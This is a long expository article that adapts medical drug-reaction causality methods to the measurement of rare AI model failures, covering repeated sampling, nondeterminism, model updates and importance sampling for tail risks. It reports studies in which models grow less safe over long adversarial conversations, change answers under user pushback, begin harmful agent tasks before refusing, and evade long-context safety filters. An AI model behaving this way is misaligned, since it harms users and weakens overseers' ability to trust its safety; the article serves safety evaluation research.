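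Later users of the Naranjo scale agreed with each other less. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011), seven assessors applied the scale to children's hospital cases and reached a kappa of about 0.45. They rated a reaction "definite" in only 12 of 560 assessments, although the team had seen cases that everyone considered definite, such as a child who developed a fever and a low white-cell count after repeated rounds of chemotherapy. In a study of 225 suspected liver injuries that LiverTox summarises, two reviewers using the scale agreed on 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17.

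The main alternative to the Naranjo scale is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and its Uppsala Monitoring Centre. An expert considers the whole case, without assigning points, and calls the link certain, probable, possible or unlikely. If the information is poor, the case is "conditional" while the assessor waits for more, or "unassessable" if the report can't support a judgement. The Naranjo scale has no equivalent categories, so a report that contains only a rash that followed a tablet gets two points, which makes the reaction "possible".

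Mouton and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they used WHO-UMC, which relies on free judgement, than when they used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of fixed questions that Gallagher's team had built to replace the Naranjo scale. Four raters assessed 48 cases and reached a kappa of 0.61 with WHO-UMC and 0.27 with the flowchart. But all four worked in the same department and were used to judging cases as a whole, while the flowchart was new to them.

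Different methods can also give different answers for the same patient. The WHO-UMC and Naranjo methods gave matching categories in 88% of 200 reports in an Indian study, *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* (2015). For flupirtine, WHO-UMC and CIOMS, a liver-specific score, matched in only about 55% of cases. The case of the 53-year-old woman with the positive rechallenge was "certain" under WHO-UMC but "possible" under CIOMS, because CIOMS gives more weight to missing clinical information.

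None of these figures shows which answers are right. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that raters could all agree and still be wrong, and that no method could establish which events were true drug reactions. They instead used the consensus of three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper. The Indian study still found no true gold standard in 2015. Gallagher and colleagues add that nobody had ever justified the points or the category boundaries. Anyone who adapts the checklist to AI failures will also have to choose weights without a gold standard to test them against.

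### When timing misleads

Questions 2, 3 and 4 concern the timing of the reaction and together provide up to five of the 13 points, enough for a rating of "probable" without any other evidence. Yet in the SAMSON statin trial, symptoms eased about as quickly after people stopped taking the placebo as after they stopped taking the statin.

A man whose muscles ache on statins only because he expects them to can still score 9, which rates his reaction as "definite". His aches start after the first tablet, fade when he stops and return when he restarts. Textbooks describe muscle pain on statins, he has had the same trouble with another statin, and his doctor finds no other cause. If he then aches on placebo too, question 6 takes off one point, which lowers the rating to "probable". If the doctor also accepts expectation as another possible cause, the score falls to 5, which is still "probable".

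Doctors seldom give placebos outside trials, so the placebo question can rarely be answered, and Gallagher's team dropped it from their flowchart for that reason. A patient's expectations are a poor explanation for an enzyme level 31 times the normal limit. When a severe injury is wrongly blamed on a drug, the real cause is more often another drug or an illness that happened to follow the same timetable than the patient's expectations.

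### Single reports that prove causation

Some reactions leave evidence that does not depend on timing. Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that a single well-documented report of such a reaction can establish causation without a rechallenge or a formal study. They describe four types.

In the first, the injury contains the drug. Triamterene, a drug that increases urine output, can crystallise in the urinary tract and form stones, which a laboratory can analyse. A stone made mostly of triamterene could not have formed without the drug. The case does not qualify if triamterene is only a small part of the stone, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there.

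The second type depends on where the injury is or what it looks like. Some chemotherapy drugs destroy tissue if they leak from a vein. The damage is around the place where the needle went in, so doctors need no further test to connect it to the drug.

Doctors can safely reproduce the third type of reaction on a small scale. For example, some drugs make the skin react to sunlight. In a photopatch test, a doctor applies the drug to some patches of skin and the same preparation without the drug to others, then exposes some of each to ultraviolet light and keeps the rest dark. A reaction only on patches that received both the drug and the light suggests that the drug is the cause. This is a rechallenge with controls, confined to a few centimetres of skin. A negative result is less informative because the test misses some true cases.

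The fourth type is infection from a medical product. BCG, a live bacterium used as a vaccine and as a treatment for bladder cancer, occasionally causes sepsis. If a laboratory finds the same organism in the patient as in the product, the infection clearly came from the product.

These reports are persuasive because each one rules out coincidence by showing a physical link between drug and injury. Checklists are meant to rule it out indirectly, by checking whether the events happened in the right order. A physical link may show which product caused the injury but not which ingredient. Aronson and Hauben note that some reactions at injection sites may come from latex in the container's stopper, in which case the cause is the formulation as a whole and may not be the drug itself.

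Most severe reactions leave no such link. In the flupirtine reports, liver biopsies from 36 patients showed damage consistent with a toxic drug. But 29 of the patients had also taken other drugs that can harm the liver, and the biopsies did not show which drug was responsible.

Aronson and Hauben also concede that a definitive report can't measure risk. One stone made of triamterene proves that the drug can form stones, but it could be the only such stone among a hundred patients or among ten million. Measuring the risk requires independent data, such as from case-crossover and case-series studies, which compare the same people's time on and off a drug.

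Even a rough estimate of how often a drug harms people requires the number of people who took it and a decision about which cases to count. Anderson and Borlak divided 155.2 million daily doses of flupirtine by a typical course of 56 days, which gives about 2.8 million patients. The rate of liver problems was about 8 in 100,000 based on all 226 reports, and below 1 in 100,000 based on only the 19 cases in which they found no competing explanation. Neither rate includes unreported injuries.

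## How does sampling a model again differ from dosing a patient again?

Anyone who applies these medical methods to AI first has to decide who the patient is. The model can be the patient, with the context as the dose and a failure as the reaction. Or the model can be the drug and its user the patient, with whatever happens to the user as the reaction.

### The model as patient or as drug

Treating the model as a drug suits harms that develop in a person over time. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an adolescent who reportedly became attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and later died by suicide. Anyone investigating whether the chatbot contributed to the death would be in much the same position as a doctor with a single case report, and would have to study one person's history and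 look for other causes without a rechallenge.

Treating the model as the patient suits questions about the model itself, such as how often a context leads to a failure, which part of the context provokes it and whether an update has fixed it. Questions about the model's users need separate answers. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common. This figure describes the model's outputs, and measuring how much better the distressed users fared would require data about them.

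Testers can repeat a test at will only when they treat the model as the patient. They can re-run the context that preceded a harmful answer ten thousand times, but they can't return a suicidal person to the state they were in before a conversation, and trying to provoke the harm again would be unethical.

Nobody seems to have published an N-of-1 trial of an AI model's rare harms under that name. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that applies an N-of-1 or single-case design to such harms. The N-of-1 papers they returned are about people. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) works out how often to switch a person's treatment when its effects linger, and *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes using AI models to suggest treatments, which N-of-1 trials would then test on patients. The papers that combine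 language models with drug-safety case assessment use the model as the assessor. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) uses models to answer the Naranjo questions about patients, and *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) uses several AI agents to write a full causality report. AI researchers already use many parts of the N-of-1 design under other names.

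### What a fresh context makes possible

In an N-of-1 trial, a doctor cannot be sure that earlier doses have worn off or that the patient's condition is stable. A tester can guarantee both for a model by starting every run in a fresh context and using a model whose parameters stay fixed. Nothing carries over from earlier runs, so every term for an earlier dose in Liang and Recht's carryover equation is zero, and the tester needs no washout period.

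Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, present software for running psychology experiments on language models, with a choice of two designs. The researcher can put many trials into one conversation, as with a human participant, so that every earlier question and answer becomes part of the next trial's context. Or each trial can have a conversation to itself. Researchers can therefore switch carryover on when they want to study it and off when it would get in the way. (A fresh context does not stop a model from recognising the wording of a test.)

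| | Dosing a patient again | Running a model again |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of earlier exposures | Traces of the drug, memories, sometimes an immune reaction | None in a fresh context |
| Number of repetitions | Typically six periods of two weeks | Thousands, all at the same time |
| Cost of a positive result | Possibly another injury | None, if the run is isolated |
| What the tester observes | Whether the reaction occurs and how bad it is | The output, and sometimes its probability |
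| What the tester can vary | The drug, its dose and the timing | Any part of the context, or the model's internal activity |
| Identity of the subject | The same person, a little older | The same model only if nobody has updated or replaced it |

Sampling a model again also allows closer comparisons than dosing a patient again, because a model can be rerun from the same starting point with and without the suspected cause, while a doctor cannot repeat a patient's week with and without the drug. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied whether eleven models change their answers when a user objects. Each test replayed a question, the model's first answer and one line of pushback. The control was the same transcript without that line. The effect of the line was the share of replays in which the model changed its answer with the line, minus the share without it. The study used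 about 760,000 replays.

Developers use the same method to find faults. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was investigating complaints that its programming tool Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers removed lines from the tool's standing instructions to measure each line's effect. They found that an instruction to keep answers short lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks before release without noticing any loss.

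However, removing part of the context can also make a model fail at its task, and the resulting drop in harm can look like a successful dechallenge. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone on 200 cases with Chinese instructions and screenshots. With the full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely in 7.5% of cases. Without the screenshot, the unsafe share fell to 1%, but safe outcomes also fell, from 62.5% to 19.2%, because the agent now mostly failed at the task. Translating only the instruction into English raised the unsafe share to 20.5%.

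A tester can sometimes see how likely an output was, even if the model did not produce it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a request to every model endpoint (one company's connection to one model) on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Of the endpoints that responded, 23% returned probabilities with the answer, but only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A harmful continuation with a one-in-a-million probability would normally be missing from such a short list. A tester who has the model's parameters can compute the probability of every token.

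### What repeating one prompt does not buy

If a tester runs one prompt 10,000 times without a failure, the rule of three puts that prompt's failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. The bound is valid because the runs are independent of each other given that prompt. It gives almost no information about other prompts, including paraphrases, which may have different failure rates.

N-of-1 trials have the same limit. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2024) explains that researchers get around it by pooling results from several participants. A tester who wants a base rate can similarly pool results from several prompts.

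Most tests use several prompts and run each one several times. Statisticians call such data clustered, and they correct for it with the design effect. With m runs of each prompt,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = total runs ÷ design effect

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two runs of the same prompt are than two runs of different prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. With ρ = 0.1, a budget of 10,000 runs is worth very different amounts depending on how the tester spends it:

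| Prompts | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000.9 | 10 |

Suppose that only a small share of prompts can produce a failure, and that each of these fails at the same rate. Then ρ is almost equal to that rate. If ρ = 0.1, for example, each of these prompts fails in about one of every ten runs.

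A prompt that fails a tenth of the time would almost certainly show a failure within 100 runs. If 100 prompts run 100 times each produce no failures, probably none of them is this kind of prompt, and by the rule of three, at most about 3% of all prompts are. Since those would fail a tenth of the time, the base rate is at most about 0.3%. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound for an effective sample of 917.

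A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate ρ. The model may fail every time on the dangerous prompts, in which case ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the only safe upper bound on the base rate is therefore about 3%, even if the tester runs each prompt thousands of times. A tester who wants a base rate should use a new prompt for each run, drawn from the use in question. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how often the model fails on a prompt that is already under suspicion.

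Huang and Zhang's results show how much prompts can differ. When a user voiced a fairly confident opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict on moral questions 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control. The difference was 91.7 points on the ten questions where its earlier answers had been most divided, and 17.5 points on those where all 21 earlier answers had agreed. (Even after 21 matching answers, the model could still answer differently up to 13% of the time.) The researchers calculated the uncertainty of these results by resampling the 240 questions. Treating every replay as an independent observation would have made their intervals far too narrow.

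Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and harmful prompt. They used only two prompts, so they don't claim to know how often the behaviour they found occurs across harmful requests.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A model with fixed parameters often gives different answers to the same request, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines explain why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

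Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. If a typical program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. But when He and colleagues repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last digit. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying answers, which was that such a chip does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

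They traced the variation to other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, which vary in size with how busy it is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request sent at two different moments may therefore get slightly different probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is more likely. The two answers then have different contexts and can diverge further.

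Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition is the same for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. The new software was slower, however. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software and 42 seconds after an improvement.

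This source of variation hardly matters to a tester who estimates failure rates at ordinary temperatures, because the random draw of tokens has a much larger effect. It does matter to anyone who runs each prompt once at temperature zero and assumes the model could give no other answer. In the Feynman experiment, a single run would have missed the "New York City" version more than 99% of the time. The variation also matters to a tester who wants to replay a harmful run exactly to find its cause. The probabilities themselves vary a little, so anyone who reads them directly should average several readings. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated throughout.

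### How carryover returns

Many AI products store facts from earlier conversations and add them to the context of later ones. Earlier conversations can therefore affect later answers even though the model's parameters stay the same, much as a patient may remember the last tablet. Deleting the stored memory works as an instant washout. Carryover also occurs within a long conversation, because each answer, including any that went wrong, becomes part of the context for the next.

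A washout can also hide the fault a tester is looking for. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It was supposed to do this once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The model then lost the reasons for what it was doing, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug affected only resumed sessions, so a test that started every run in a fresh session would never have found it. Anthropic's own use and evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

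Agents raise a further difficulty because they change their surroundings. If an agent deletes a file in one run, the next run starts without that file, even if the model's context is new. The tester has to restore the files, accounts and databases before each run. That is easy inside a simulated computer, but some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. AgentHarm, a test set that measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, therefore uses imitations of tools such as web search and social media.

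Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, used AgentHarm and found that in a small share of refusals, the agent began the harmful task before refusing to continue. By then it may already have gathered information or used other services, but a judge who reads only the final message would count the run as safe.

### When the subject changes

A patient who returns for the sixth period of a trial is recognisably the person who started it, but a model can change between tests and keep the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a company can alter a model already in use, including further training, new standing instructions, compression, and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

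Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes from outside. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, requested a single token in response, and compared the probabilities over time. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose parameters are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers flagged only large, sudden shifts, but they had no confirmation that the changes were real. Of the four companies they wrote to, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

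The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a year-long trial like SAMSON would probably include a change, while a one-day test would have about a one-in-400 chance. Speed is therefore an advantage of testing a model. Testers can also mix the conditions in random order, so that an update partway through does not look like an effect of the suspected trigger.

Random order does not help if the context determines which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained the router continuously on users' behaviour, and smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI was also testing a safety router that could pass a single message to a stricter model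 if the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. A tester who added a suspected emotional trigger to a conversation might therefore have compared two different models, whereas an N-of-1 drug trial compares the drug and the placebo in the same patient.

Routing can also go wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults that affected several Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted output on one of the three kinds of hardware that Anthropic uses to run the same models. Users' reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different machines.

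In the Claude Code case of 2026, Anthropic had changed the reasoning effort, the handling of old reasoning and the instructions in its own products. The models were unaffected, and programmers who connected to them directly saw no difference. Outside testers usually connect directly too, so they would have tested a system that behaved differently from the one people were complaining about.

Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. It usually makes models less safe, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which it sometimes made them more likely to refuse. A failure rate measured on the full model may therefore be too high or too low for a compressed version.

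A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping an exact copy of every version it releases, along with the standing instructions, settings and software. An outside tester can keep a copy only if the model's parameters are public. Once a company has withdrawn the last copy of a model, nobody can repeat a run on it.

### What counts as a dose

Doctors suspect a drug more strongly if a higher dose makes the reaction worse. For a model, the dose could be the length of the context, the number of turns in a conversation or the strength of a suspected instruction. Published experiments have varied all three.

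Salmani and Lewis varied the number of turns in a conversation. They paired each of three open models with a second copy of itself, which played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. An automated judge rated the first reply safe in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and request. That share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st.

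This is a clear dose-response, but it is hard to say what the dose is, because as a conversation goes on, the context gets longer, the user repeats the request and the model's earlier concessions accumulate. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the decline to the number of turns alone. They found that the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the latest message can't be the whole explanation.

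Hadeliya and colleagues varied only the length of AgentHarm tasks, adding up to 200,000 tokens of filler. With random tokens as filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the original rate according to its results section. The added length had opposite effects on the two models, just as a drug can have opposite effects on two patients. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals doesn't simply mean it became safer, because it also got much worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than its safety training caused many of the refusals. Its refusal rate fell again at 800,000 tokens.

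The amount of suspicious material may matter less than its share of the context. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety filters, which are models that look for harmful content. When harmless text surrounded an unsafe passage, the filters caught 76% of unsafe cases at about 250 tokens but 25% at 32,000. When repeats of the unsafe passage replaced the harmless text, detection at 32,000 tokens was about 42 percentage points higher. In pharmacological terms, the filters responded mainly to concentration. Testers who use such a filter to judge long conversations may therefore miss many failures.

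A stronger instruction does not always have a stronger effect. Huang and Zhang showed models three versions of a user's opposing opinion, each more confident than the last, and the models' tendency to change their answers did not increase steadily with the stated confidence.

The most precise doses come from experiments on a model's internal activity. In activation steering, researchers find a pattern of activity associated with a trait, multiply it by a chosen number, which is the dose, and add the result to the model's activity as it runs. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly straight dose-response lines for one small model. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), the measured effect also changed steadily with the dose, but about a quarter of the outputs were unusable at the highest dose.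 *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that effects levelled off or reversed at high doses.

Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity without altering it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used a message in which a user mentions taking Tylenol and changed only the amount, from 1,000 to 9,000 milligrams. Some internal features responded to the amount before the model began its answer. To make sure these features were not just responding to larger numbers, the researchers subtracted the response to a similar message about a number of steps.

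All these experiments measured outcomes common enough to count in an ordinary test, such as refusals, changed verdicts and shifts in tone. None measured a dose-response for a severe failure that occurs once in a million runs. Since effects can level off or reverse even for common outcomes, a tester should not rule out a suspected trigger just because failures don't increase at higher doses. The Naranjo scale likewise subtracts no points when a higher dose does not make the reaction worse.

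## How can a failure too rare to observe be measured on one prompt?

Suppose a tester already suspects one prompt and wants to know its failure rate. By the rule of three, a prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes 100 failures, or a million runs, because the random error in a count is roughly the count's square root. If the rate is one in a million, the same accuracy takes 100 million runs. Several papers from 2026 use far fewer runs, usually by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase.

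### Ten thousand runs of one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They ran each request once with randomness switched off, then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0. A language model trained for the task scored how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure.

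| Model | Requests that failed in a single run | Requests with at least one failure in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repetition also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had been run about 1,000 times, and to more requests after that. All five models are fairly small and have public parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

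The right-hand column counts requests, so one that failed once in 10,000 runs counts the same as one that failed half the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) instead estimated how often each prompt fails. The study tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. In a standard safety test with three runs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

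Broadwater concludes that the short test hid the difference between the models. But running the same prompts more often only makes the estimate of the average failure rate more precise; it doesn't change the rate one should expect. Applying the short test's scoring rule to the 100-run results gives Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. These are too far below the reported scores for the gap to be chance, so the two tests probably judged answers differently.

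A more solid result is how much the comparison depends on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Also answers that never clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Failures this common need no special method. The rest of this section covers failures too rare to appear in a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary runs.

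### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that fails often, and give each answer a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability of answer x under the real model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer a failure and 0 if not. After k draws from the altered model,

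estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum over all draws of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The fraction p(x)/q(x) is the weight. If the altered model produces an answer 5,000 times as often as the real one, each appearance of that answer in the sample gets a weight of 1/5,000. This weighting cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is correct on average.

Suppose 250 of 500 draws are failures, and those failures have an average weight of 0.0002. The estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. A tester who ran the real model 500 times would have only a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

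The researchers made the altered copy with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. A stronger change produces more failures, but they resemble the real model's failures less. The researchers therefore used a tenth of the requests to search for a strength that balanced the two. They could also blend in some of the real model's probabilities at every token, which guarantees that the copy can give any answer the real model can. Without that guarantee, the estimate could leave out some failures.

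In most cases, 1,000 weighted draws gave about the same rate as 10,000 ordinary runs. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 draws. It also estimated rates of flattery and invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where those faults were rarest.

The reference rates estimated from ordinary runs are imprecise, however. Ten failures in 10,000 runs are compatible with any rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The comparison also left out every request that never failed in 10,000 runs. For Phi-4, the paper reports one rate of five in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

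The method needs access to the model's parameters, to alter the model and to calculate the weights. For most commercial models, only the developer has this access. Angell and colleagues tested single questions on models that do not reason at length before answering. They outline extensions to reasoning models and to longer conversations, in which a simulated user would have to write the user's messages, but they did not test either one.

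### When the altered model fails differently

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows what limits the saving. For N draws,

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the altered model's failure rate. D measures how differently the two models distribute their failures, and is zero if the altered model produces every kind of failure in the same proportions as the real one. With r = 0.5, D = 0 and N = 500, the relative error is about 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need five million runs, 10,000 times as many, to measure a one-in-10,000 failure as accurately. Angell and colleagues achieved a much smaller reduction in runs, which suggests that their altered model was far from meeting these conditions.

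The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model's mix of failures differs from the real model's. Suppose the real model has only two harmful answers, A with a probability of 0.00006 and B with 0.00004, so the true failure rate is 0.0001. Suppose also that the altered model gives A half the time and B once in 100,000 draws. In 500 draws, the only harmful answer will almost certainly be A, and the estimate will be about 0.00006. In about one of every 200 sets of 500 draws, B will appear with a weight of 4 and raise the estimate to about 0.008, 80 times the true rate. These errors balance out over many sets, but a tester who runs only one will nearly always get an estimate that is too low.

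The tester could not detect the problem from the 500 draws. All the observed failures would have the same weight, so the estimate would look very precise. Yang and colleagues stress that the weights of observed failures cannot prove that the altered model covers the unobserved ones. Long answers make a mismatch more likely because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio for every token. A ratio of 0.95 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 0.00004.

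Their own method trains the altered model to produce the event more often and penalises it for departing from the original. They tested the method on very rare events whose true rates they could calculate, such as a particular token appearing within the next 50. At each step the model assigns that token a probability, even if it produces a different one, so they could calculate the true rate from these probabilities without waiting for the token to appear.

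For events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 draws to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. With training of the altered model included, the method used about 1/950 as much computation as ordinary sampling.

The efficiency gain shrank as the events became more complicated. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the gain was 11-fold at best, and the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling for the more common combinations. Harmful answers are more complicated still because they can take countless forms, so summing token probabilities can't give their true rate. The experiments show that importance sampling can measure one-in-a-billion events if the altered model is good enough, but a tester studying real harm has no comparable way to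 check whether it is.

### Extrapolating from altered models

Another method, logit path extrapolation, also uses an altered model but calculates no weights. Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a score, called a logit. The method blends the scores of the real model and a less safe copy:

blended score = α × real score + (1 − α) × altered score

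The blend is the altered model at α = 0 and the real model at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are still common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends the line to α = 1. If the blend fails in 10% of runs at α = 0.4, in 1% at 0.6 and in 0.1% at 0.8, the extrapolated rate for the real model is 0.01%.

A test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, used harmful requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 runs. The task was to identify which requests would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling and also did better than importance sampling. This reduction does not apply to measuring a rate, because a method can sort prompts well and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten.

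No theory guarantees that the line stays straight, and the mismatch problem is harder to overcome than with importance sampling. If the altered model gives answer A and almost never B, the line follows A's rate to α = 1 and leaves B out. More draws would eventually correct an importance-sampling estimate, but here they would only make the tester more confident in the wrong line.

### Sampling only the real model

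*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use altered models. It starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals and puts more of the remaining effort into those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look suspicious. The method might continue 500 copies drawn from the suspicious ten and 500 drawn from the other 990. Each group keeps its total weight, so each copy of a suspicious answer has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and each other copy has a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198. At the end, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that failed.

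The estimate is correct on average even if the method is bad at spotting suspicious answers, but more attempts are then wasted. When Liu and colleagues grouped unfinished answers at random, 91% of their attempts found no failure. The best way to spot suspicious answers combined the model's internal activity early in the answer with the judge's score later on, so this version also requires access to the model's internals. For one failure with a rate of about one in 80,000, it was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

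The paper also tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples for each estimate. For a request about illegal goods, the failure rate was 0.25% in 10,000 ordinary runs. Angell and colleagues' method estimated 0.57%, and the new method estimated 0.31%. For disinformation, the reference rate was 2.6%, and Angell and colleagues' method estimated 1.8% while the new method estimated 2.2%. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and averaged only five attempts, but the rival's errors are large for failures this common.

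They also changed the definition of failure after sampling from a small story-writing model, lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic and reusing the existing samples. Under the broadest definition, two methods that concentrate on the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low. Three of the four versions of the new method were about 1% to 2% off, and the fourth was 14% off. Definitions of harm change often enough for this to matter, and samples collected under an old definition may contain very few of the newly included failures.

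*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics. The method takes a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring texts with more extreme scores on some measure. After many repetitions, correcting for this preference gives the probabilities of these scores under the original model. The method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could in principle use it.

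Dorman and colleagues searched the output of a small model trained on children's stories for passages that were very hard to read, not for harmful ones. Some of the most extreme were long strings of repeated syllables, to which the model nonetheless gave a high probability. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, eight million generated texts were enough to find passages with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Direct sampling cannot check such a figure, and the researchers found that some of their estimates for the rarest texts could still change substantially with longer sampling.

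The technique also needs a score that rises gradually as a text approaches the event. Readability provides one, but an agent either has or hasn't deleted a database, so there are no intermediate values to score. When Yang and colleagues tested the technique on token events with known rates, it found none with a rate below about one in 100,000, even though they allowed it more computation than their own method.

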